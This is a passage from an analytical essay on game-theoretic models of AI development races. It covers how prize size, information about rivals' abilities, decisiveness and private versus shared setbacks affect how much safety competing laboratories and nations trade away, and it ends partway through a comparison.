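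If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, the model can account for the assumed speed without a prize. At 10 percent, *V* is 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that impatience and uncounted hazard contribute. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He argues, reasonably, that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but a laboratory acts on what its own leaders believe, and leaders who put that risk at 10 percent would go at least this fast even without a prize.

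His discount rate of 3 percent a year also seems low for a company that depends on investors. At 15 percent a year, discounting and uncounted hazard would account for 3.75 percent a month, leaving 4.5 percent attributable to the contest.

The danger and the timing come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026. The example assumes an 18-month takeoff, three companies, a 75 percent risk at full speed and a 40 percent risk under regulation. AI Futures Project gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. The 40 percent was a judgment about a system of outside risk assessors, but Gan uses it as the result of a 12-month pause, which determines how much safety a month of research adds. If takeoff is shorter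 than about 13 months, no value of κ makes half of all compute the equilibrium. With κ at its baseline value, laboratories facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the limit.

The model also fixes safety research at 5 percent. As Gan points out, a laboratory that could choose would move its customers' compute into safety research, because serving customers earns nothing in the model's payoffs. With the safety share fixed, the model covers only the incentive to go faster and can't show whether a bigger prize draws money and people away from safety research.

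Laboratories in the model also can't change speed partway through, although most of the danger comes at the end. The AI Futures Project criticizes constant limits on research compute because most of the delay they cause comes early, when systems are less capable and delay is less useful. A rule that slowed development mainly in the last stage might reduce the risk as much as Gan's common rule does without stretching the takeoff period to 69 months.

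Still, if laboratories believe that racing is very dangerous and are no more impatient than Gan assumes, impatience and uncounted hazard are not enough to make them race this hard. Something else must reward speed, and the prize is the obvious candidate.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that open source, like a common rule, makes laboratories stop at *V* = *r* if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same system. One laboratory's research brings the finish forward for everyone and adds hazard to the shared system, so the laboratory gains no lead from it. In a private race, a laboratory gets the full benefit of finishing a month sooner and counts a third of the added hazard. With a shared system, its research changes the common finishing date and the common hazard in the same proportion, so it weighs them as the industry would.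 Average research falls to 0.06 percent of compute.

Actual releases differ from those in the model. A laboratory that publishes after a delay has a head start until then, which restores part of the contest. Private research outside the shared system has the same effect. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan interprets the danger as misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, so the model also leaves out deliberate misuse of what the laboratories publish.

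The AI Futures Project proposes a partial version, in which companies would have to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with some exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful.

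### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees the process. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although laws might follow, according to its text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

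Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. The accord places no limit on research, so every term in *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π stays the same. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this, because each company would still choose its own speed.

The audits might still lead companies to do more safety research. To estimate the upper range of that effect, Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The laboratories respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, taking the extra compute from customers, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4 percent. Gan also considers audits that make safety research 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed, but they speed up, and it falls only to 66 percent.

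A drop from 75 to 53.6 percent is a large benefit, though, nearly as large as that from halving the prize share. The accord doesn't require companies to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety, so the real effect could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because the accord calls for companies to fix the problems that auditors find. If they delayed a system's release until they had fixed them, the audits would slow them down, a possibility the model doesn't include.

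### From laboratories to countries

The condition for a race between laboratories can apply to any number of competitors, and with two countries it becomes *V* = 2*r* + κπ. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, a priority share of 0.75 gives the same 53 percent risk that he finds for two laboratories. At φ = 0.2, π is 0.11 and the countries stop at a *V* of 1.3 percent, which puts the risk between 12 and 33 percent. But κ is a guess about how customers reward an early product, and there's no reason to expect military or political advantage to depend on arrival dates in the same way.

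Countries also differ from each other more than the laboratories in this model do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls "diffusion". If the leading country's laboratories followed the 0.06 percent common rule, the rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, the laboratories need to use at least 0.85 percent of their compute for research.

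A domestic rule therefore achieves much less when the rival ignores it. The chance of a catastrophe from either country is 80 percent if both race and 72 percent with the leader at 0.85 percent research. The best constant speed that keeps the leader ahead uses 2.5 percent and leaves a 57 percent risk, including 33 points from the rival's system. The leader could stay ahead with much less research, so the desire to stay ahead doesn't explain this choice. Gan assumes that the rival builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader, so slowing further would give the less careful program more time to become dangerous. Like Tan's saviour premium, this reason for speed would remain even if the leader had nothing to gain from winning. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the rival's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, 2.5 percent research leaves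 an 83 percent risk.

For governments, Gan replaces the commercial prize with the value of strategic control, *Z*, and adds a value *Y* for surviving, regardless of who is in control. He sets *Z* = 4 and *Y* = 1, and says there is no evidence on which to base either number. In the precipice model's terms, enmity is *Z*/(*Y* + *Z*) = 0.8. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The countries split control equally unless only one of them advances.

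If nations gain from AI mainly through adoption, *Y* should be larger and *Z* smaller. The last column of this table swaps the two values and leaves everything else unchanged. Gan's paper does not include this swap.

| What the two countries do | Payoff with *Z* = 4, *Y* = 1 | Payoff with *Z* = 1, *Y* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 3.85 |
| It advances, the rival pauses | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| It pauses, the rival advances | 0.6 | 3.0 |
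| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.9 |

With Gan's values, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Swapping the values makes pausing the better choice for each, even without a treaty. If *Y* + *Z* stays at 5, advancing is always better when enmity is above 0.64, and pausing is always better when it is below 0.49. Between those thresholds, each country prefers to do the opposite of its rival.

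These thresholds depend on the assumption that one country's restraint cuts the risk from 40 to 20 percent. If the risk stayed at 40 percent even when only one country advanced, a country would match an advancing rival at any enmity above 0.4, but if its rival paused, it would still pause too unless enmity exceeded 0.93.

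## What competitors know about each other and how much a small lead decides

In the precipice model with a capability spread of µ = 0.5, two nations take full care once the priority share φ falls to 0.25. In this version of the model, neither nation knows its own ability or the other's. Real competitors know more than that, and what they know changes how much a smaller prize helps. In the other two versions, teams know either only their own ability ("private information") or everyone's ("public information").

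### When each team knows only its own ability

With private information, a team can choose its safety level *s* to suit its ability *x*. In equilibrium, abler teams take more care but still have higher scores, so the ablest team always wins. With two teams, a team of ability *x* wins with probability *x*/µ. The derivation is much like the one for no information:

1. Suppose the team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. If safety rises with ability at a rate *s*′, a rival's score rises by only 1 − *s*′ for each unit of ability, because the rest goes into extra care. The cut therefore lets the team overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − *s*′) abler, and its chance of winning rises by ε/(µ(1 − *s*′)).
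2. Each loss that turns into a win is worth *se*, as before. The expected gain is ε*se*/(µ(1 − *s*′)).
3. The team would have won anyway with probability *x*/µ, so the expected cost is ε*x*/µ.
4. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *se* = *x*(1 − *s*′). If *s* is a fixed multiple of ability, *s* = *kx*, then *s*′ = *k* and *ke* = 1 − *k*, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*).

With *n* teams, the same steps give

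*s*(*x*) = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. The least able teams are the most careless, because a team that almost never wins loses almost nothing by making its system less safe.

The winner is the ablest of the *n* teams, and its ability averages *n*µ/(*n* + 1). If µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, no team reaches full safety, and the chance of disaster is

1 − *n*µ / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

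### When everyone knows everyone's ability

With public information, only the two ablest teams matter. Let Δ (capital delta) be the leader's margin in ability over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to drop just below *s* − Δ, and its win is then worth about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to stand aside as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *es* is no more than Δ. The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so

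*s* = Δ / *e*

again up to a maximum of 1. With a margin of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses *s* = 0.125. With an enmity of 0.2, it chooses 0.5.

(Less safe outcomes can also be equilibria here. If the runner-up takes no care at all, the leader has to lower its own level to Δ to stay in front. Once Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches Δ/*e* as the luck disappears, which supports the choice that Armstrong and colleagues made.)

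### The same race in three versions

The next table gives the chance of disaster for two nations with µ = 0.5. As in the earlier calculations, a disaster destroys only the gain from AI, so enmity equals the priority share. The percentages follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas but do not appear in their paper.

| Priority share φ | No information | Public information | Private information |
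|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 72% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 59% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 19% | 70% |
| Close to 0 | 0 | close to 0 | 67% |

For example, at φ = 0.8 the risk is 1 − 1/(3 × 1.8) = 0.81 with private information and 1 − 0.5/(3 × 0.8) = 0.79 with public information. At φ = 0.2, the leader in the public case takes full care when the margin exceeds 0.2, which happens in 36 percent of races. Those races add 0.36 to the average safety level and the others add 0.29, for a total of 0.65.

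Lowering the priority share from 0.8 to 0.2 eliminates the risk if no nation knows any nation's ability, including its own, and cuts it by more than half if every nation knows every nation's ability. If each nation knows only its own ability, the same change lowers the risk by just 9 percentage points.

In that last column, nations with almost nothing to gain from winning still run a two-in-three chance of disaster, because they don't want a less careful rival to win. Take a nation with ability 0.3 when φ is close to zero. Its safety level is about 0.3, and its rival's is about equal to the rival's own ability, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The nation wins 60 percent of the time, and when it loses, the winner's safety level averages 0.4. The chance of a safe outcome is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. If this nation alone took full care, it would always lose, and the chance of a safe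 outcome would fall to the rival's average of 0.25. This is similar to Tan's saviour premium, except that here the nation is right that the rivals it beats are less careful.

If the priority share φ is zero, full care by everyone is also an equilibrium, since no nation minds losing to a perfectly safe rival. With any positive φ, however small, it is no longer an equilibrium. The weakest nations, which have almost no chance of winning by ability, give up a little care to improve their odds. Slightly abler nations then have to do the same to stay ahead of them, and so do progressively abler ones.

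(Armstrong and colleagues say that when µ is low, adding teams will "certainly" make this version more dangerous. Their formula has an exception when enmity is very low. At *e* = 0.05 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 68 percent with two teams and 65 percent with five, because the ablest of five teams is usually more careful than the ablest of two.)

What firms know about ability also matters for the windfall clause, which Bova and colleagues analyze only for public abilities, to keep the exposition simple. In the earlier example, two firms that knew neither firm's ability had to pledge 79 percent of the prize to reach full safety. By the formulas above, the same pledge would leave a 42 percent chance of disaster if abilities were public and a 73 percent chance if each firm knew only its own.

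Publishing the teams' abilities lowers the risk when abilities vary little but raises it when they vary widely. With a wide range of abilities (µ = 3) and a large prize (φ = 0.8), the risk is 12 percent with private information and 24 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information a winner is careless only if it is weak, which means both teams must be weak, and that quickly becomes rare as µ grows. Under public information the two teams only have to be close in ability, which becomes rare more slowly. A smaller prize (φ = 0.2) nearly removes the harm from openness, with a risk of 5 percent under private information and 7 percent under public information. When abilities vary less (µ = 0.5), a smaller prize makes openness more useful. Publishing abilities then lowers the risk by 38 percentage points at φ = 0.2, compared with only 2 points at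 φ = 0.8.

### Adding luck to the race

In all three versions, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead calculate each state's chance of winning from the difference between the two states' scores, using the same logistic curve as Roussel and colleagues. They write decisiveness as *m*, which equals 1/σ, so Roussel and colleagues' σ of 0.1 corresponds to *m* = 10. At *m* = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning regardless of the scores, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the precipice model.

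Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead counts for more, because a state then gains more from the same cut in safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness under no information and private information, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when the leader always wins than when the winner is decided by a coin toss. In their simulations of that case, risk rises sharply with the decisiveness parameter *m*, then falls slightly once *m* passes about 20.

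Luck also removes the stubborn risk in the last column of the table. A short argument, which is not taken from their paper, shows that no state's safety level falls below 1/(*me*), whatever the states know:

1. Take the state with the lowest safety level, *s*. (Under private information, this is the ability at which a state would be least careful.) If its chance of winning is *p*, cutting safety by ε adds ε*mp*(1 − *p*), which is at most ε*mp*.
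2. When the cut turns a loss into a win, the state gains *s* minus (1 − *e*) times its rival's safety level. The rival's level is at least *s*, so the gain is at most *es*.
3. The expected gain is therefore at most ε*mpes*, and the expected cost is ε*p*.
4. If the gain were smaller than the cost, the state would take more care. In equilibrium *mes* is therefore at least 1, unless the state is already at full safety.

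With *m* = 5 and φ = 0.2, both nations take full care even if each knows only its own ability, while the version without luck gives a 72 percent chance of disaster. With *m* = 10, the risk is at most 50 percent. The argument holds only if luck plays some part. Without luck, a nation of very low ability has almost no chance of winning, so it has nothing to lose by being careless, and carelessness then spreads to higher levels of ability.

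### What happens when states reveal their capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities can have two opposing effects on safety. States that discover they are far apart can both take more care because the race is nearly settled, while states that discover they are close both cut safety drastically to get ahead.

Luck weakens the second effect much more than the first. Between level states, cutting safety by ε raises the chance of winning by *m*ε/4. The expected gain is *m*ε*se*/4 and the expected cost is ε/2, so

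*s* = 2 / (*me*)

The next table compares this case with one in which the leader is 0.3 ahead. Enmity is 0.8 throughout. The right-hand column comes from solving the two states' equilibrium conditions numerically.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of disaster, level states | Chance of disaster, leader 0.3 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 75% | 63% |
| No luck | 100% | 63% |

Without luck, two states that know they are evenly matched take no precautions, since the slightest cut in safety would win the race. With luck at *m* = 10, a slight cut no longer guarantees a win, and their risk falls by 25 points. In the uneven race, the same amount of luck barely changes the risk. The leader is a little more careful (*s* = 0.42, up from 0.375), but the laggard, whose safety level is only 0.22, now wins about a quarter of the time.

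Under private information, states never learn that they are level or that one of them is too far behind to compete, so their choices respond less to decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is therefore safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At the extreme where luck plays no part, the precipice formulas give a 49 percent risk of disaster in both cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that it is never safer for a state to learn its own ability than for both states to know nothing.

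*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the exception as a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees a win. This description omits how much the competitors' capabilities vary. For two teams with µ = 0.5 and no luck, public information is never more dangerous than private information, and the two are equally dangerous at an enmity of 1. The case for secrecy therefore also requires competitors whose abilities vary enough that they would probably not have been close.

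Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk (South Africa's nuclear program) | High risk (the intercontinental missile race) |
| **Public information** | High risk (the space race) | Low risk (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The U.S. Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the buildup.

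But the United States was not behind in 1961. It had a false belief about its rival, whereas the states in the model are uncertain but assign the correct probabilities. False beliefs can greatly reduce care in the public version too. Two nations that are 0.2 apart with φ = 0.2 would take full care if they knew it, but none if they both believed they were level and luck played no part.

The other cases are looser illustrations because they mostly show how fast states built weapons or rockets rather than how careful they were. South Africa's secrecy kept rivals from responding, but it is hard to say who was racing against it. Most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had other reasons not to build a bomb, including the threat of retaliation.

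*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in a race and their opponents' behavior influenced how unsafely they developed. In the public version of the precipice model, a laggard is also less careful than the leader, but both become more careful as the gap widens. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who are far behind behave this way, but the evidence is weak because the finding came from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, the race was short, and an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk.

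### Decisiveness multiplies the effect of the prize

The formula for level states, *s* = 2/(*me*), depends only on the product of decisiveness and enmity. Halving the priority share therefore makes level nations exactly as careful as halving decisiveness would. The next table gives their chance of disaster, again with *e* = φ.

| Decisiveness *m* | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.2 | Reduction from 0.8 to 0.2 |
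|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 points |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 0 | 75 points |
| 20 | 88% | 75% | 50% | 38 points |
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 80% | 15 points |
| No luck | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Where a lead decides little, wide adoption has nothing to add. At *m* = 2 the nations already take full care at every priority share, because cutting safety would hardly improve their chances. Wide adoption helps most in the middle of the table. At the bottom it stops helping level nations, since a nation that can win for certain with a tiny cut will make that cut for any prize at all. (Nations that aren't level still benefit. Averaged over all the margins two nations with µ = 0.5 might have, the public-information risk without luck falls from 79 to 35 percent.)

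Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same interaction in simulations with µ = 0.72, where a very decisive race can become about as dangerous as possible while enmity is still low. So Ding's theory could be right about economic growth but make little difference to safety if the remaining 10 or 20 percent of the gain went to whoever was a week ahead.

How decisive a race for advanced AI would be depends on how researchers develop it. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that if known algorithms and more computing power are enough, the team with more computing power will probably win and *m* is high. If success needs a new idea, there are many places to look and *m* is low. They conclude that unpredictable progress, usually regarded as a danger, may make a race safer by giving competitors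 less reason to take risks.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and American spending on it soon grew enormously. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race becoming more decisive and therefore less careful. The history is consistent with that reading, but the United States entered the war in December 1941, which raised the value of winning at about the same time, so the effects of decisiveness and the value of winning can't be separated in this case.

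If AI follows this pattern, competitors would be most tempted to cut safety near the end, when they can see what remains to be done. A priority share low enough for competitors to take full care early in the race might then be too high. For example, level nations with φ = 0.2 take full care up to *m* = 10 but run a 50 percent risk at *m* = 20.

### Measuring what competitors know

The modelers disagree about which column of the first table applies in reality. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat that case as a lower limit on what states know and consider private information more realistic, because states guard their military research. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the gap between them, and leave uncertainty about it to later work.

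Before training a new system, a company could record what it expects the system to be able to do, and an auditor could compare the forecast with the result to measure how well the company knows its own ability. Large errors would mean that it knows little, which is the safest condition in these models.

An auditor with access to several companies could test what they know about each other by asking each one to estimate the abilities of its rivals' best unreleased systems, then checking the answers. Accurate estimates would suggest that the public version applies. Without such access, outsiders have little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and evaluate most advanced models, particularly those they use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026)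 notes that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

These are gaps in what the public knows, and rivals may know more. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants also mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting, both of which would tell rivals something. If companies do keep their best systems hidden, the race moves toward the private column, where a smaller prize helps least. (Hidden progress also makes it harder for rivals to sustain a mutual slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh find.)

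One could in principle measure decisiveness from past races to smaller milestones, such as the first system to reach a given score on a difficult test. This would mean recording each leader's advantage some months beforehand and how often leaders with a similar advantage finished first. Leads in the model are in units of safety, where 1 is what a competitor would gain by dropping all its precautions, so one would also need to know how much time precautions take. If dropping them all would save six months, a competitor that is three months ahead has a lead of 0.5. If competitors with that lead win 73 percent of the time, *m* is about 2, and level rivals would take full care at any priority share. If they win 92 percent of the time, *m* is about 5, and level rivals would take full care only at priority shares up to 0.4. The same records would give a rough value for the capability spread µ.

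If only one side's spies succeed, one nation could know the size of the gap between them while the other has to guess, a situation that none of the three versions covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments may target companies' internal models as intelligence priorities, since these can be more capable than anything on the market. A leader with good intelligence could see that it had a safe margin and slow down, while the laggard, unaware that it was so far behind, kept neglecting safety to catch up.

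## Whether a disaster hits only the careless competitor or everyone

In most of the models above, a disaster ruins every competitor, but many real failures mainly damage the company that caused them. A company that rushes out a faulty product may have to withdraw it and compensate its customers, while its rivals go on selling theirs. Bearing these losses itself should make the company more careful. But careful companies then have less to fear from a hasty rival, and less reason to want the whole industry to slow down.

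When a disaster would hit only the careless competitor, the prize for finishing first is both a reason to hurry and part of what that competitor would lose if hurrying caused one.

### A race with a private setback

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race between two players over many rounds of development. In each round, a player develops either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster and saves the cost of precautions. The players also earn some income along the way, from products they sell before anyone reaches the final goal. The model has six quantities:

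- *R*, the number of rounds a safe player needs to finish
- *v*, the speed of unsafe development, where safe development has a speed of 1
- *b*, the income in each round, which the players divide in proportion to their speeds
- *c*, the cost of a round's precautions
- *B*, the final prize, which goes to whoever finishes first, or half to each if they tie
- *p*, the chance that a player who is always unsafe suffers a setback

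(Han and colleagues write *W* and *s* for the first two, but those letters have other meanings in the models above.)

A player who is unsafe half the time is half as likely to have a setback as one who is always unsafe. A player who has a setback loses everything it has earned, but its rival's earnings are unaffected. The next table gives a player's income in one round, both as a formula and as a number for *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

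| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*v* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | *vb*/(*v* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

Within a single round, unsafe development always earns more than safe development. The full model also includes a chance that someone detects unsafe development, in which case the player loses that round's income. The calculations below set that chance to zero.

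To add the prize, Han and colleagues spread it over the length of the race. Two safe players finish together after *R* rounds, so each receives *B*/2*R* per round. As *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains, an unsafe player facing a safe one finishes in *R*/*v* rounds and takes the whole prize, which comes to *vB*/*R* per round. The average payoffs per round are then:

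| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is always safe** | *B*/2*R* + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*v* + 1) − *c* |
| **Player is always unsafe** | (1 − *p*) × (*vB*/*R* + *vb*/(*v* + 1)) | (1 − *p*) × (*vB*/2*R* + *b*/2) |

Han and colleagues simulate a population whose members tend to copy anyone who is earning more and occasionally try a strategy at random, rather than working out their best replies. Of two strategies, the *risk-dominant* one is more likely to take over. This is the better choice for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

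### Three regions, and the effect of a large prize

If the prize is very large compared with the income from each round, only the terms containing *B* matter.

1. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when *B*/2*R* is more than (1 − *p*)*vB*/2*R*. Dividing both sides by *B*/2*R* leaves *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.
2. Safety is risk-dominant when *B*/2*R* + 0 is more than (1 − *p*)(*vB*/*R* + *vB*/2*R*). Dividing again leaves *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

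The prize has dropped out of both conditions. They divide races into three regions, shown here for *v* = 1.5.

| Risk of a setback | What the population does | What would pay the players more | Name of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Develops safely | Safe development | Compliance zone |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Develops unsafely | Safe development | Dilemma zone |
| Below 0.33 | Develops unsafely | Unsafe development | Innovation zone |

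Once the prize dominates the other payoffs, making it ten times larger does not move either border. Adding competitors raises the upper border but leaves the lower one at 0.33. With five players, safe behavior prevails only when the risk is above 0.94, because the group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe player who takes the prize.

At the other extreme, the race is so long that the prize is negligible compared with the income from each round. With the numbers above, safe development gives the players a higher payoff when the risk is above 0.5, and always being safe is risk-dominant above 0.64. A smaller prize therefore helps modestly in this model, shrinking the dilemma zone from 0.33–0.78 when the prize dominates to 0.50–0.64 when it is negligible.

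Han and colleagues also include players who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race for a large prize, these players don't change the borders, because an unsafe rival still finishes first. In a long race, copying is risk-dominant over constant unsafe play at any risk above 0.25. At risks between 0.25 and 0.5, the population can therefore be more careful than is best for its members, and Han and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage risk-taking in that range.

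That advice holds only if the harm stays with the racers, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the players' average payoff. For example, a short race with a risk of 0.2 falls in the innovation zone. A pair of unsafe players finishes three such races in the time a pair of safe players finishes two. Each safe player earns 2 × *B*/2 = *B*, and each unsafe player earns 3 × 0.8 × *B*/2 = 1.2*B*. But each unsafe player also has 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 setbacks on average. If each setback causes outsiders a loss of more than a third of the prize, their total loss exceeds the player's gain of 0.2*B*, and unsafe development is worse for society.

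### A worked example with and without the prize

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han adapted this game for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They kept *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *v* = 1.5 and set the prize at 100. Their race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine rounds. The player who has advanced further at the end wins. Only a player who wins or ties for first place can suffer a setback.

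Over nine rounds, the expected payoffs are:

- Both always safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each.
- Only one unsafe: (1 − *p*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − *p*) × 121.6 for the unsafe player, and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the safe one.
- Both always unsafe: (1 − *p*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − *p*) × 68 each.

Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 121.6, so the risk *p* must be at least 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium if (1 − *p*) × 68 ≥ 5.4, so *p* must be at most 0.921. Between these two values, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

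Without the prize, the four payoffs become 9, (1 − *p*) × 21.6, 5.4 and (1 − *p*) × 18. Mutual safety is then an equilibrium when *p* is above 0.583, and mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when *p* is below 0.70. The next table extends the calculation to other prizes, which Domingos and Han don't consider.

| Prize *B* | Both gain by being safe if risk is above | Mutual safety is an equilibrium above | Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium below | Safety is risk-dominant above |
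|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.543 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.515 | 0.921 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.502 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

A smaller prize makes mutual recklessness harder to sustain. At a risk of 0.8 and a prize of 100, a player facing an unsafe rival gets 13.6 by being unsafe too and 5.4 by being safe. Without the prize, it gets 3.6 by being unsafe, so it does better by being safe.

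But a smaller prize also makes mutual safety harder to sustain, because a player who takes the risk has less to lose. At a risk of 0.55 and a prize of 100, a player facing a safe rival gets 54.7 from playing unsafe and 59 from playing safe. With no prize, it gets 9.7 from playing unsafe and only 9 from playing safe. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the risk level at which safety becomes risk-dominant barely changes.

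The prize widens the range of risks at which two players can be stuck in unsafe play that makes both worse off. With a prize of 100, this can happen at any risk between 0.13 and 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.70 without a prize.

These equilibria assume that each player is either always safe or always unsafe. A player could instead make one unsafe move at the start, take a half-step lead, and then be safe for the rest of the race. At every level of risk they tested, Domingos and Han find that this strategy beats an opponent who is always safe. In a race of exactly nine rounds with a maximum risk of 0.9, one unsafe move carries a 10 percent risk, so the player expects 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8) = 99.4, against 59 for being safe throughout. Without the prize, the same strategy yields 9.4 instead of 9, so almost all of the gain comes from the prize.

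Domingos and Han compare four strategies and find that, at a maximum risk of 0.9, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and never faces a setback, because only winners face one. Staying behind does not protect the player if the winner's disaster hits everyone.

### What a setback destroys

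Cutting the prize to zero removes the gain from AI, while wide adoption would give most of that gain to both nations, whoever finishes first. Suppose each nation can gain 100 from AI and the priority share is φ = 0.2. The winner then gets 100, the loser gets 80, and the game's other numbers stay the same. The result depends on whether a careless nation that has a setback also loses the 80.

If the nation keeps the 80 after a setback, for example by buying its rival's system, the 80 appears in every outcome and cancels, so the race is the same as one with a prize of 20. If the setback destroys the 80 as well, perhaps because an accident turns the public against the technology, a careless nation risks much more. Against a safe rival, a safe nation gets 90 + 9 = 99 and a careless one gets (1 − *p*) × 121.6, so mutual safety is an equilibrium at any risk above 0.19. If both are careless, each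 gets (1 − *p*) × 108, while a nation that plays safe against a careless rival gets 85.4, so mutual carelessness is an equilibrium only up to a risk of 0.21.

Han and colleagues also consider disasters that destroy some or all of a safe player's payoff when its rival is unsafe. When the prize is large and the race short, sharing the damage makes little difference, because a safe player facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has only its small income left to lose. In a long race, sharing the damage makes unsafe play more common. With the numbers used above and a negligible prize, always being safe is risk-dominant only above 0.74 when the disaster is fully shared, compared with 0.64 when it is private.

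In their shared version, a second careless player doesn't add to the danger created by the first. The chance of disaster therefore doesn't affect how a player should respond to an unsafe rival, as in Tan's model. The next table compares the three cases using the payoffs from the worked example.

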